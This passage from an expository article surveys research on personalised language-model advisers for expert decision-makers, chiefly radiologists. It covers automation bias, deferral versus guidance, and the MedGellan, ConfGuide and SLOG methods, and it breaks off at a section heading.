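# Personalised large language models as advisers to human experts

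## Why experts may need different advice

A personalised adviser is an AI system that helps one particular expert make decisions and is fitted to how that person errs, works and responds to advice, rather than to a task or an average user. The expert, a trained person such as a radiologist, still makes the decision and is responsible for it. Much of the research comes from radiology, where some hospitals already use AI tools alongside the person reading the scan. Most of those tools produce a flag or a probability. Large language models can write to the expert in sentences, which gives far more choice in what to tell each expert.

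Two radiologists might read the same chest X-ray, which shows a cracked rib and a small pneumothorax (a collapsed lung, visible here as a thin rim of air between the left lung and the chest wall). The first radiologist rarely misses a fracture but often overlooks a small pneumothorax, and the second has the opposite weakness. A note from the adviser about the lung would help the first but only take up the second's time. Whether a note helps also depends on how the radiologist responds to warnings. A radiologist who dismisses most warnings gains little from a correct one, and one who accepts them all will accept the wrong ones too.

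### The parts of the problem

*The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) breaks such a situation into parts. There is a case (the X-ray) and a correct answer, which nobody involved knows for certain. The expert forms a first judgement, receives advice, and then makes a final decision, which may differ from the first judgement. In the paper, the advice recommends a specific decision, and each decision has only two possible answers.

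In that setting, a recommendation can improve the decision only when it contradicts the expert's first judgement, and then exactly one of the two is right. Suppose an adviser contradicts a radiologist on 20 films and is right on 12 of them. If the radiologist accepts 10 of the 12 correct recommendations and 2 of the 8 wrong ones, she makes 8 more correct decisions than she would have without advice. If a colleague receives equally accurate advice on 20 such films but accepts 6 of the correct recommendations and 7 of the wrong ones, he makes one fewer correct decision than he would have without it.

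Wolczynski and colleagues conclude that a less accurate model can be the better adviser to a given person if it is strong where that person is weak. They add that contradicting an expert takes up the expert's time, so an adviser should sometimes withhold its advice. Their system makes recommendations using explicit rules rather than a language model, and they evaluated it partly on simulated human behaviour.

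Over-reliance is following wrong advice when one's own judgement would have been right, as when a radiologist correctly sees clear lungs but reports pneumonia because the software flagged it. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice when one's own judgement is wrong, as when a radiologist misses a blood clot and then dismisses the software's correct flag. Misjudging the adviser's accuracy can lead to either. In the theoretical model of *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker who estimates an AI's success rate at 70% when it is 65% may hand over too much work, and one who estimates it at 60% does too much by hand.

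Anchoring means sticking to the first answer seen, whatever its source. A radiologist who sees "normal" on the screen before looking at the film may search it less carefully. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Who Goes First?* by having 19 veterinary radiologists work with an AI tool that showed its output either at the start or only after they had made a provisional decision.

Automation bias is deferring to a suggestion because a machine produced it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gives an example from breast imaging, in which radiology residents (doctors still in specialist training) saw incorrect risk estimates from a language model. Even when residents had put the image in the correct diagnostic category, they changed the patient's management to follow the incorrect estimate in 19.4% of cases.

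The hope is for complementarity, in which the expert and adviser together do better than either alone. For example, software might detect a pneumothorax that a radiologist missed, while the radiologist spots a broken rib that the software missed and can tell which of the software's flags to trust.

### The models that write the advice

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word is, given a stretch of text. It writes by choosing a word, adding it to the text and repeating the step. The probabilities depend on a very large number of numerical settings, called parameters, which training adjusts using a huge body of text. A vision-language model also accepts images. One component turns the picture into lists of numbers that the text-writing component can process alongside words, so the model can describe an X-ray or answer a question about it.

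Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of chosen examples. Fine-tuning on a few thousand chest X-rays and their reports would push a general model towards writing like a radiologist. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a person or a program scores it, and training adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. This method doesn't need example answers for the model to copy. The score might be a radiologist's rating of the text, or it might depend on whether a radiologist reached the right diagnosis after reading it.

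In *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023) proposed an approach called learning to guide, which fine-tunes a report-writing model on an expert's quality ratings so that it describes what matters in a scan and leaves the diagnosis to the expert. Their first test used scores computed from existing reports, with no radiologist taking part. The choice of raters matters a good deal, because training on one person's ratings would fit the model to that person, while pooling ratings from fifty people would fit it to an average that may describe none of them.

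### What to fit, and to whom

A designer can thus tailor an adviser to a task, an average user or one individual. The designer can separately choose whether the adviser offers advice on a case, what form the advice takes and what it contains. The table applies these choices to the chest X-ray.

| Target | Whether to advise | Form | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A task | Stay silent on kinds of film the model often gets wrong | A written description, because the task has many possible findings | Findings relevant to pneumonia |
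| An average user | Advise on films that most radiologists misread | The format that raised accuracy most in a test group | Findings that radiologists as a group overlook |
| One individual | Advise where this radiologist errs more often than the adviser | A marked region, for someone who skips text | The pneumothorax for the first radiologist, the rib for the second |

An adviser fitted to the group average (the middle row) can fail badly. If the two radiologists in the example make up the whole test group, the pneumothorax and the rib appear equally neglected on average, so the adviser has no basis for prioritising either finding for either person. Fitting an adviser to each expert (the bottom row) is worthwhile only if experts differ in what they gain from advice and someone can measure the difference.

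### How much experts differ in what they gain

The most detailed evidence comes from one experiment, reported by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 227 practising radiologists to read past patients' chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was an image classifier, not a language model, and gave only a probability for each of 15 findings. "Correct" here means close to the average opinion of five senior chest radiologists.

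The classifier was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists, yet access to it did not improve their diagnoses on average. It helped when they were unsure and did harm when they were confident. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own information, a form of under-reliance the researchers call automation neglect. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent evidence, although these were based on the same film they had read themselves.

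An average effect of zero can result from gains and losses that cancel out. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists from the same experiment. Of these, 107 read 60 cases once each, half of them with AI. The other 33 read 60 cases under all four conditions, with two weeks between sessions. The study measured error as the distance, on a scale of 0 to 100, between a radiologist's stated probability and the reference, and gain as the drop in that error with AI.

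Individual results ranged from a loss of 1.295 points to a gain of 1.440, after a correction that pulls noisy estimates towards the group mean. These changes are small, but unaided error was also low, at about 6 to 14 points, because many of the findings are rare and radiologists usually rule them out correctly. On whether a film was abnormal at all, the range was much wider, from a loss of 8.9 points to a gain of 5.6.

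Neither experience, a specialism in chest radiology nor familiarity with AI tools predicted which radiologists gained from AI assistance. Yu and colleagues used all three traits to split 136 radiologists into a half they expected to gain less and a half they expected to gain more. The first half gained 0.091 points and the second 0.070, whereas a perfect predictor would have produced halves that differed by 0.828 points. Each half's figure is uncertain by about a third of a point either way, so the test could have missed a modest effect of experience, though probably not a strong one.

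Smaller studies, by contrast, often find that AI helps less experienced clinicians more. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that AI help raised junior pathologists' accuracy by 12.5 percentage points and senior pathologists' by 4.4, but it had only eight participants. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a comparison from Singapore, the share of cancers detected rose by 4.7 percentage points among junior residents, 8.7 among senior residents and a statistically insignificant 2 among consultants, so the gain did not fall steadily with experience.

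Reviews of this literature are cautious. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* notes that many of the studies it compares had only one reader in an experience group. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* warns that its figures do not prove that juniors benefit more, because the studies it draws on define "junior" differently.

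Experience seems to give some protection against bad advice. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, tested how radiologists respond to suggestions they believe come from an AI. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the 27 participants saw scripted suggestions, 12 of them wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Groups can differ on average while their members overlap heavily, so a hospital that knows only how long someone has practised knows little about what that person will gain from advice.

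Yu and colleagues found no significant link between radiologists' unaided skill and their gain from AI across all radiological findings taken together, although skill looks like a more promising predictor. They measured skill on one set of cases and gain on another. If both are measured on the same cases, a radiologist who happens to have a bad run without AI will look weak, and will also seem to improve with AI simply because the bad run ends. Measuring them that way produced a strong but spurious link.

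Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, qualifies that result. He reanalysed the same experiment, using all 227 radiologists and scoring each assessment as right or wrong. He also added a second trait, calibration, which is how close a person's average confidence comes to their accuracy. A radiologist who is 90% sure on average and right 90% of the time is well calibrated on this measure.

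Lower accuracy alone was associated with larger gains only at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.052), but the association doubled when calibration was held constant. Gains were then 0.685 percentage points larger for each standard deviation of lower accuracy and 0.493 points larger for each standard deviation of better calibration, compared with an average gain of 0.52 points. A plausible explanation is that weak readers have more to gain but benefit only if they can tell when they are likely to be wrong. However, this is a reanalysis, not an independent replication. Neither association is significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists that may correspond to the one in the earlier paper, and Martin did not test years of experience.

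Radiologists also vary widely in how often they agree with AI in daily practice, although this does not show how much they benefit from it. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists in one hospital system before and after it introduced software that flags blood clots in the lungs. Some radiologists rejected half of the flags and others almost none, with no clear relation to experience. Part of this variation must be chance, because some radiologists saw very few flags. The quarter with the fewest scans read a median of seven, and the software flagged only about one scan in nine.

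Radiologists who rarely inspected the software's alerts and those who inspected them most often both agreed with positive flags 81% of the time, compared with 91% for those in between. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group was bypassing the tool and the second was vetting it. An adviser that recorded only how often each person disagreed with it could not distinguish these two groups, even though they need quite different help.

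In the analysis by Yu and colleagues, the accuracy of a classifier's advice predicted its effect on radiologists more clearly than any of their personal traits did. When the classifier's probability was within 20 points of the reference, its help reduced radiologists' error by 0.679 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, which was rare, their error rose by 16.8 points, so they evidently could not always spot a bad prediction.

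Without a trait that reliably identifies who will benefit, Yu and colleagues recommend measuring each radiologist's response directly, on cases that resemble the intended patients, before deciding whether to provide the tool. This requires many readings. Their repeated design took 240 from each participant, and the result describes a person's response to one classifier that presents its output in one way. A language model can word the same finding in many ways, and the same radiologist may respond differently to each.

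## Guidance, recommendations and deferral

Before a designer can tailor an adviser's wording to one radiologist, someone has to choose how much of the decision to give the machine. The radiologist's task in reading the chest X-ray from the previous section, which shows a cracked rib and a small pneumothorax, differs under guidance, recommendations and deferral.

An adviser that makes recommendations gives the expert a specific decision. For example, a radiologist opens an X-ray, sees "pneumothorax: present; fracture: absent" beside it, and accepts or overrules each answer.

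Learning to defer trains a system to decide some cases itself and pass the others to a human. In radiology, for example, if the system is confident about a film, it makes the diagnosis and the radiologist never sees the film. Otherwise, it passes the film to her without any advice.

Learning to guide trains a system to produce guidance for every case, and the human makes every decision. The guidance describes the features of the case that bear on the decision but doesn't say what to decide. In this example, it might read: "Thin white line parallel to the left chest wall, with no lung markings beyond it. Small step in the outline of the seventh left rib." The radiologist still has to conclude that the lung has partly collapsed and that the rib is broken.

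### How deferral works

Banerjee, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Guide Human Decision Makers with Vision-Language Models*, set out deferral in order to argue against it. Their paper expands the 2023 proposal for learning to guide, and its latest version dates from March 2026. A deferral system has two parts. A predictor $f$ turns a film $x$ into a diagnosis, and a deferral policy $d$ sends each film either to the predictor or to the human $h$:

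$$\text{decision}(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } d(x)=\text{machine}\\ h(x) & \text{if } d(x)=\text{human}\end{cases}$$

The simplest policy sends the human every film about which the predictor is unsure, regardless of how accurate the human is. Suppose the predictor has an 80% chance of being right about a film and the policy requires 90%. The film goes to the radiologist, and if she gets only 70% of such films right, deferring has made a correct diagnosis less likely. Later methods use records of human decisions to learn a policy that makes the human and predictor as accurate as possible together. Some train the predictor at the same time, so that the predictor and policy adapt to each other. A policy trained on records from one radiologist instead of a pool would follow her error profile (how often she is wrong on each kind of case), so a designer could personalise deferral too.

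### The argument for learning to guide

Banerjee and colleagues point out that anyone who sees a machine's decision is open to the anchoring and automation bias described earlier. When the machine instead defers a case to a person, that person gets no help, and deferred cases are typically the hardest. They argue that guidance avoids both problems because it comes with every case and contains no decision to anchor on.

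The point about anchoring applies more to recommendations than to deferral. Under strict deferral, nobody reviews the decisions the machine makes itself, which prevents anchoring but also leaves those decisions unchecked. Anchoring can arise when a person has to review or sign the machine's decisions.

The paper lists five requirements. The top three in the table apply to any arrangement between a human and a machine, and the other two apply to guidance.

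| Requirement | What it demands | Verdict of Banerjee and colleagues on deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Complementarity | Better decisions on average than either party makes alone, or equally good ones for less mental effort | Achievable |
| Synergy | The same improvement on each individual case | Overlooked, since only one party works on each case |
| Reliability | Decisions more dependable than either party's own | Compromised |
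| Interpretability | Guidance that the expert at hand can understand | Does not apply |
| Informativeness | Guidance that bears on the decision at hand | Does not apply |

Banerjee and colleagues then connect the rows by arguing that if an expert understands the guidance and it focuses on what matters, her decision on that case should improve, and that if each decision improves, so does the average. Understanding the guidance should also help her judge whether to trust it. These steps are plausible, but they assume that the guidance is accurate. A radiologist can understand a sentence about a rib fracture, and the sentence can bear directly on her diagnosis, even when there is no fracture. The paper treats invented findings as a separate limitation.

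Only interpretability refers to a particular expert. The 2023 paper had "personalized" in its title, but the 2026 version tailors its guidance to a task and leaves differences between experts to future work.

### Wrong recommendations and physicians

The best test of the anchoring premise with a language model and trained physicians is a trial in Pakistan, registered in *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) and reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using and criticising AI output, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o but did not have to. Half of them received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the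 six cases. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Three physicians marked each answer against a rubric without knowing which group it came from. Answers earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, the final choice of diagnosis and sensible next steps. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The groups' scores for the final choice of diagnosis alone were 90.5% and 76.1%, respectively.

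So planted errors do reach the final diagnosis, even among physicians trained to spot them. It is harder to tell how much of the gap between the groups is due to over-reliance. A physician over-relies on a false hint only if his own judgement would have been right, and the trial did not measure this because it had no group without ChatGPT. A physician who would have missed a diagnosis on his own might find it with a true hint and still miss it with a false one. He would then add to the gap even though the false hint made him no less accurate.

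*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier trial that randomised 50 physicians to work with or without a model. Access to the model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, yet the model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had the model seem to have left much of what it could offer unused. Banerjee and colleagues worry about the opposite failure.

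Another remedy for bad recommendations is to keep them but add cues about their reliability. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a similar trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in the recommendations for three of six cases. One group saw the recommendations alone. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating derived from three language models of different families. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so their separate effects are unknown, and both cues were the same for every physician who saw them.

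### Evidence without a verdict

An experiment testing whether guidance does better than a recommendation has to vary what people see while keeping the underlying system the same. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment at Google DeepMind, reported in *Human-AI Complementarity*, with lay people rather than experts. They recruited participants online and screened them for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. Participants judged whether single sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate.

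An AI checker did the same job. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted answers and took the majority verdict from the rest. They measured its confidence as the share of those answers that agreed with the majority.

The checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of unaided people. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, the checker was right on only 60.5% and the people on 71.3%. Passing those sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. This is the simplest form of learning to defer, with a threshold on the machine's confidence.

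Jain and colleagues then showed different groups different parts of the checker's output. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, participants who saw none of the output were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw the search results and selected quotations, without any reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. No other format gave a significant improvement.

The reason is that the effect of the help depended on whether the checker's hidden verdict was correct. On sentences where it was correct, the quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where it was wrong, people with the quotations scored 64.0% and people without them 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the reasoning and the verdicts raised accuracy to about 86% on the sentences the checker got right but made people significantly less accurate than unaided people on the ones it got wrong, and these gains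 and losses roughly cancelled out.

This is the best support that learning to guide has for its claim about anchoring, but the quotations were verbatim text from web pages, which readers could open to check. A vision-language model's description of an X-ray is its own reading of the image, so it is more like the checker's reasoning than the checker's quotations. Reasoning without a verdict did not significantly improve accuracy across the 280 sentences.

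The benefit also faded in a later round, when the pool of participants had more practice and unaided accuracy on the whole set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped on the hard sentences, and the full output with verdicts and confidence now lowered accuracy. Radiologists have years of practice at reading films, so a benefit that disappears as people improve may not carry over to them.

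The same experiment weakens the complaint that deferral leaves people unaided. Jain and colleagues gave people the quotations on the sentences that the machine had deferred to them, and accuracy on the whole set rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of that rise may reflect practice, because participants from earlier rounds could return. A hospital could likewise attach guidance to every deferred film, but nobody would check the films on which the machine was confident and wrong.

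Having a human decide every case can make the results worse. According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* argues that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together. Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving people out of the decisions on the 1,638 sentences where the checker was confident. Learning to guide does not allow for this.

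Even deferral may not improve accuracy much. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) points out that combining human and machine judgements helps only if the two make different errors and there is a way to exploit the difference. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tried the idea on a wider range of tasks. The AI was wrong and the humans right on only 8.9% of items, and combining their judgements added 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. On tasks like these, the gain in accuracy is too small to justify having a person decide every case, so the reason for doing so would have to be control over the machine.

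### Guidance that implies a decision

Banerjee and colleagues mainly claim that their method keeps the human in control. In 2023 they wrote that responsibilities "cannot be shifted", because the human takes every decision by design. In the 2026 version they go further and conclude that this prevents automation bias.

The design guarantees that a human takes the decision, but not that the human reaches it independently. The sample guidance at the start of this section, about a line beside the chest wall with no lung markings beyond it, is a standard description of a pneumothorax, and any radiologist would read it as the diagnosis. If the line is really a fold of skin, which can look much the same, the description misleads the radiologist about as badly as the word "pneumothorax" would.

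What an adviser includes or leaves out can imply an answer, just as its wording can. An adviser that writes three sentences about the lung and none about the ribs suggests that the ribs are normal, even if every sentence is true.

More informative guidance is also closer to a recommendation, because the decision is easier to work out from the text alone. Banerjee and colleagues rely on this in one of their own tests. The images show coloured solids, and the "decision" is whether an image satisfies rules such as containing one large green sphere or one small rubber cube. A program, rather than a person, makes the decision by searching the guidance for the relevant objects and applying the rules, without looking at the image. Guidance therefore scores well only if it settles the answer, which makes it a recommendation to anyone who knows the rules.

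A sentence about a line near the chest wall may well still make a radiologist more likely to catch a mistake, because it gives her something specific to look for on the film, which a bare "pneumothorax: present" does not. The results with quotations suggest this too. Experiments are needed to measure the size of the effect, which could differ from one radiologist to the next.

### MedGellan

The prompt for MedGellan shows how hard it is to stay neutral. Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues (2025) describe this system in *Medgellan*. Their earlier method, SLOG, fine-tunes a model on ratings of its guidance. To avoid the cost of fine-tuning, MedGellan uses an ordinary language model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, and changes only its instructions.

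The model generates an initial suspicion from the triage note, which records a patient's symptoms and vital signs on arrival at the emergency department, then revises it using the radiology report. The researchers call this "Bayesian-inspired", after the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, but the model calculates no probabilities. It writes a summary for the physician, giving its confidence in words such as "high" or "moderate".

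Under MedGellan's prompt, the model must not give a final diagnosis but must give the "most probable clinical concerns", such as "high likelihood of X". A physician who reads that pneumonia is highly likely has effectively received a recommendation. She also has little chance to question it, because she receives the guidance instead of the patient's records.

In the tests, four language models took the place of physicians. For each of 1,366 hospital admissions, they predicted the patient's diagnosis codes from the triage note alone, from the note and the radiology report together, or from the guidance. The score was F1, which is high only when a system names most of the correct codes (recall) and few of the codes it names are wrong (precision). Micro F1 pools all the codes before calculating the score.

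Guidance gave the highest F1 for all four models. When Llama 3 70B stood in for the physician and predicted codes at the broadest level, micro-F1 rose from 0.39 with the raw records to 0.50 with guidance. Recall rose from 0.27 to 0.40, while precision fell from 0.72 to 0.65.

That result is odd because the same model wrote the guidance from the same records, so the guidance gave the simulated physician no new facts about the patient. The most likely explanation is that a language model predicts codes better after an intermediate summary than directly from raw notes. A human physician who can already read a triage note might not get this benefit.

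### ConfGuide and conformal risk control

ConfGuide also works without fine-tuning, but the decision-maker still sees the image. Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues (2026) designed it to shorten guidance (*Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-Generated Guidance*). Text about all 14 findings on every chest X-ray is a lot to read, so ConfGuide first drops the findings that look unlikely and then gives arguments about the rest.

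An image classifier, which is not a language model, gives each finding a score between 0 and 1. The filter keeps a finding if its score is above $1-\lambda$, so a larger $\lambda$ keeps more findings. Banerjee and colleagues choose $\lambda$ with conformal risk control, which uses cases with known answers to set a threshold that keeps the average rate of some error on new cases below a target.

The error here is the miss rate, the share of the findings present on a film that the filter removes:

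$$L(\lambda)=\frac{\text{findings present but removed}}{\text{findings present}}$$

For the film with the rib fracture and the pneumothorax, a filter that keeps the pneumothorax but drops the fracture has a miss rate of one half. The miss rate is set to zero for a film with no findings.

The researchers calculated this rate on 202 calibration films for a range of values of $\lambda$. With $n$ calibration films and a target of $\alpha$, the method takes the smallest $\lambda$ for which

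$$\frac{L_1(\lambda)+\dots+L_n(\lambda)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha .$$

The extra 1 in the numerator stands for the worst possible result on the next film. With 202 films and a target of 0.45, the miss rates must total at most 0.45 × 203 − 1 = 90.35, or about 0.447 per film. Raising $\lambda$ can only lower the miss rate, so the smallest value that passes also leaves the radiologist the least to read.

If new films come from the same population as the calibration films, the expected miss rate on them is guaranteed to be at most 0.45. On 500 test films, the observed rate was 0.43. The guarantee covers only the average, so a filter can meet it while missing one kind of finding nearly every time. It also assumes that the target was fixed in advance, but Banerjee and colleagues chose theirs after looking at how the miss rate changed with the target.

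The filter removes more than two-fifths of the findings present on an average film, which makes it a strange safeguard for a diagnosis. But cutting the miss rate to about 9% would have meant keeping 11.6 of the 14 findings, so very little would have been filtered out. With a target of 0.45, the filter kept about 7.3. The researchers preferred that target because the miss rate stayed flat for targets between 0.45 and 0.55, which suggested that small changes in the calibration data would not matter much.

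For each remaining finding, MedGemma, Google's medical vision-language model, then writes two or three sentences in favour and two or three against. Its instructions explain that an automated system flagged the finding and that one side may be much weaker than the other, and they tell it not to defend the flag. It must name the most likely alternative explanation, and write a fixed sentence if it sees nothing in the finding's favour. In one example, the case for an enlarged heart is that the outline looks wide, and the case against is that a film taken from front to back magnifies the heart.

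Arguing both sides is meant to prevent anchoring. Jain and colleagues tested a similar approach by showing one group two versions of the checker's output, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. Those participants did not over-rely on the checker, but they gained nothing from it when it was right. ConfGuide, by contrast, allows lopsided arguments, which might preserve more of the benefit.

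Two general-purpose vision-language models took the doctor's role in the main tests. Each saw the image and the filtered findings, with or without the arguments. With the arguments, micro-F1 (out of 100) rose from 47.1 to 50.8 for GPT-4o-mini and from 42.3 to 48.9 for Qwen3-VL-8B. The average F1 over the 14 findings, which weights rare and common ones equally, rose by less than one point for both models.

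With the arguments, recognition improved for some findings and worsened for others. GPT-4o-mini recognised 80% of the films with atelectasis (collapse of part of the lung), up from 59%, but only 40% of those with fluid in the lung tissue, down from 81%. Results were worst for pneumothorax, the condition in the radiologist's case. Nine test films showed a pneumothorax, and the filter kept the finding on eight of them. Neither simulated doctor confirmed any of the eight after seeing the arguments, although Qwen had confirmed two without the arguments.

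When given the arguments, both models matched the filter's precision and recall exactly for an enlarged heart, as they would if they had confirmed every flag. The arguments against apparently changed no decisions on that finding. It is unknown whether a cardiologist or radiologist would read them more critically. Two clinicians tried the system on 15 decisions each, which is too few to draw conclusions from. Banerjee and colleagues call for a large study with human participants.

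In the tests, the decision-maker could not review the findings that the filter had removed, so on an average film the machine alone ruled out nearly half of the 14 findings and left the doctor to decide the rest. This brings back, within a single film, part of the division of labour that learning to guide was meant to replace. The recall figures imply that the filter discarded 487 of the 1,392 correct labels in the test set, including 228 of the 261 for tubes, pacemakers and other devices. A radiologist looking at the film could still notice a discarded finding, but she would have no guidance on it, and after reading a page of careful argument about seven other findings, she might believe that the machine had already dealt with the rest.

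## Tuning a language model on ratings of its guidance

SLOG (Surrogate-based Learning to Guide) tunes the language model's parameters on ratings of its guidance, whereas MedGellan and ConfGuide leave the parameters unchanged.

Ratings take a lot of expert time, though. A radiologist who has to read a film and grade a paragraph about it can rate far fewer examples than fine-tuning usually needs. SLOG uses her few ratings to train a surrogate, a small model that predicts how good a piece of guidance is, and the surrogate then rates the rest of the guidance.

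### The loop

In the 2023 version, Banerjee and colleagues describe a loop of four steps:

1. The generator, which is the model that writes the guidance, describes a small set of X-rays. For each text it also produces an embedding, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model.
2. The expert reads the guidance for each X-ray and scores how well it supports a decision.
3. The surrogate learns to predict the score from the embedding.
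4. With the surrogate held fixed, training adjusts the generator for a few passes through the data so that its texts earn higher predicted scores.

The loop then repeats with the adjusted generator. Fine-tuning changes the embeddings, so each round needs a new surrogate, which takes very little compute compared with fine-tuning.

The surrogate also makes the training simpler. A radiologist's score of 4 out of 10 doesn't show which parameters to change. The surrogate is a formula, so a computer can work out how a small change to each parameter would alter the predicted score. For efficiency, Banerjee and colleagues don't use reinforcement learning, which works without such a formula.

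### The loss

Fine-tuning minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\text{loss}(g)=\text{text loss}(g)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[s(z)]$$

Here $g$ is the generator, $z$ is the embedding of a text it writes, $s(z)$ is the surrogate's predicted rating, and $\lambda$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The text loss is the usual language model loss, which is low when the generator gives a high probability to the words that radiologists wrote about the same film.

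The text loss ties the generator's output to the film, but used alone it would teach the generator to imitate existing reports, including routine remarks that have no bearing on the decision. Training on the predicted rating alone would remove that tie, and the generator could drift towards any wording that the surrogate overrates.

Suppose the radiologist who overlooks small pneumothoraces gives each of three texts a rating out of 10. She gives 3 to a text that doesn't mention the edge of the lung, 5 to one with a single phrase about it, and 7 to one with two phrases. If we replace the embedding with the number of such phrases, $n$, the surrogate $3+2n$ fits her ratings exactly. The table compares three versions of the generator that training might produce, using invented text losses.

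| What the generator writes | Text loss | Predicted rating | Total at λ = 0 | Total at λ = 1.5 | Total at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary report, silent on the lung edge | 20 | 3 | 20 | 15.5 | 5 |
| The same with one phrase on the lung edge | 22 | 5 | 22 | 14.5 | −3 |
| Six phrases on the lung edge for every film | 40 | 15 | 40 | 17.5 | −35 |

The ordinary report has the lowest loss at λ = 0, the useful one at λ = 1.5, and the repetitive text at λ = 5. The surrogate predicts a rating of 15 out of 10 for the repetitive text because it extrapolates linearly from the radiologist's ratings, and she never rated anything like that text. In this example λ has to be between 1 and 1.8, but a designer could find that out only by showing the radiologist the new texts.

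*Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a similar tension between getting the findings right and matching the original report's wording. Training only for correct findings gave a clinical F1 of 0.514 and a BLEU-4 score of 0.046. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a text shares with the original report. Rewarding both goals from the start gave 0.510 and 0.081, and training for correct findings first and adding the wording later gave 0.516 and 0.097. BLEU more than doubled while clinical accuracy hardly changed, so a BLEU score is a poor guide to whether a report is right.

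### Rating the text or rating the decision

In the 2023 design, the expert rates the guidance, so her ratings can contain the same errors the adviser is supposed to help her avoid. A radiologist who overlooks small pneumothoraces may give full marks to guidance that leaves one out, and the surrogate then learns her error.

The March 2026 version by Banerjee and colleagues instead rates guidance by whether the radiologist's diagnosis after reading it is correct, so an omission that leads the radiologist to a wrong diagnosis lowers the rating. This method requires a known correct diagnosis for every rated film.

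The later version also trains the surrogate once and keeps it frozen, so ratings don't have to be collected in every round. But the surrogate is trained only on original reports and on guidance that the generator produced before tuning, and the texts it has to score become less like either as tuning continues.

### The 2023 test

The 2023 experiment tested only the surrogate. Banerjee and colleagues used MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,100 chest X-ray images and 227,827 reports, and computed the "human" ratings from the reports. Each report's rating was the sum of its scores on a standard list of conditions: +1 for each condition it described as present, −1 for each it described as absent, and 0 for each it left unclear or did not mention.

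This sum is an odd measure of useful guidance because it reflects how ill the patient is more than how much the text helps. A report that carefully rules out ten conditions gets −10, while one that mentions none of them gets 0.

The surrogate learned from 7,374 examples. On 1,627 others, its root-mean-square error (RMSE, the typical size of its errors) was 0.1828. Banerjee and colleagues call this "well within the variance" of the ratings, which they report as 0.1817, and conclude that a simple model can generalise human judgements.

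The answer depends on whether 0.1817 is the variance or the standard deviation of the ratings. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root, so only the standard deviation is in the same units as the RMSE. A surrogate that ignored the text and always guessed the mean rating would have an RMSE equal to the standard deviation.

If 0.1817 is a variance, the standard deviation is 0.426. The surrogate's error of 0.1828 would then be less than half the standard deviation, and the surrogate would explain 1 − 0.1828²/0.1817, or 82%, of the variation in the ratings, which would be a good fit. If 0.1817 is a standard deviation, the same calculation gives 1 − (0.1828/0.1817)², or about −1%, which is no better than guessing the mean.

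The workshop version of the paper makes the second reading more likely. In that version, Banerjee and colleagues trained the surrogate on 13,753 examples, tested it on 3,073, and obtained an RMSE of 0.1744 against a "variance" of 0.1701. Both numbers were lower than in the other version, and they were again almost equal. A surrogate that had learned nothing would produce this pattern, whereas on the first reading the same coincidence happened twice. The 2023 result is therefore weak evidence that a surrogate can learn even computed ratings.

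### Decisions by a simulated expert

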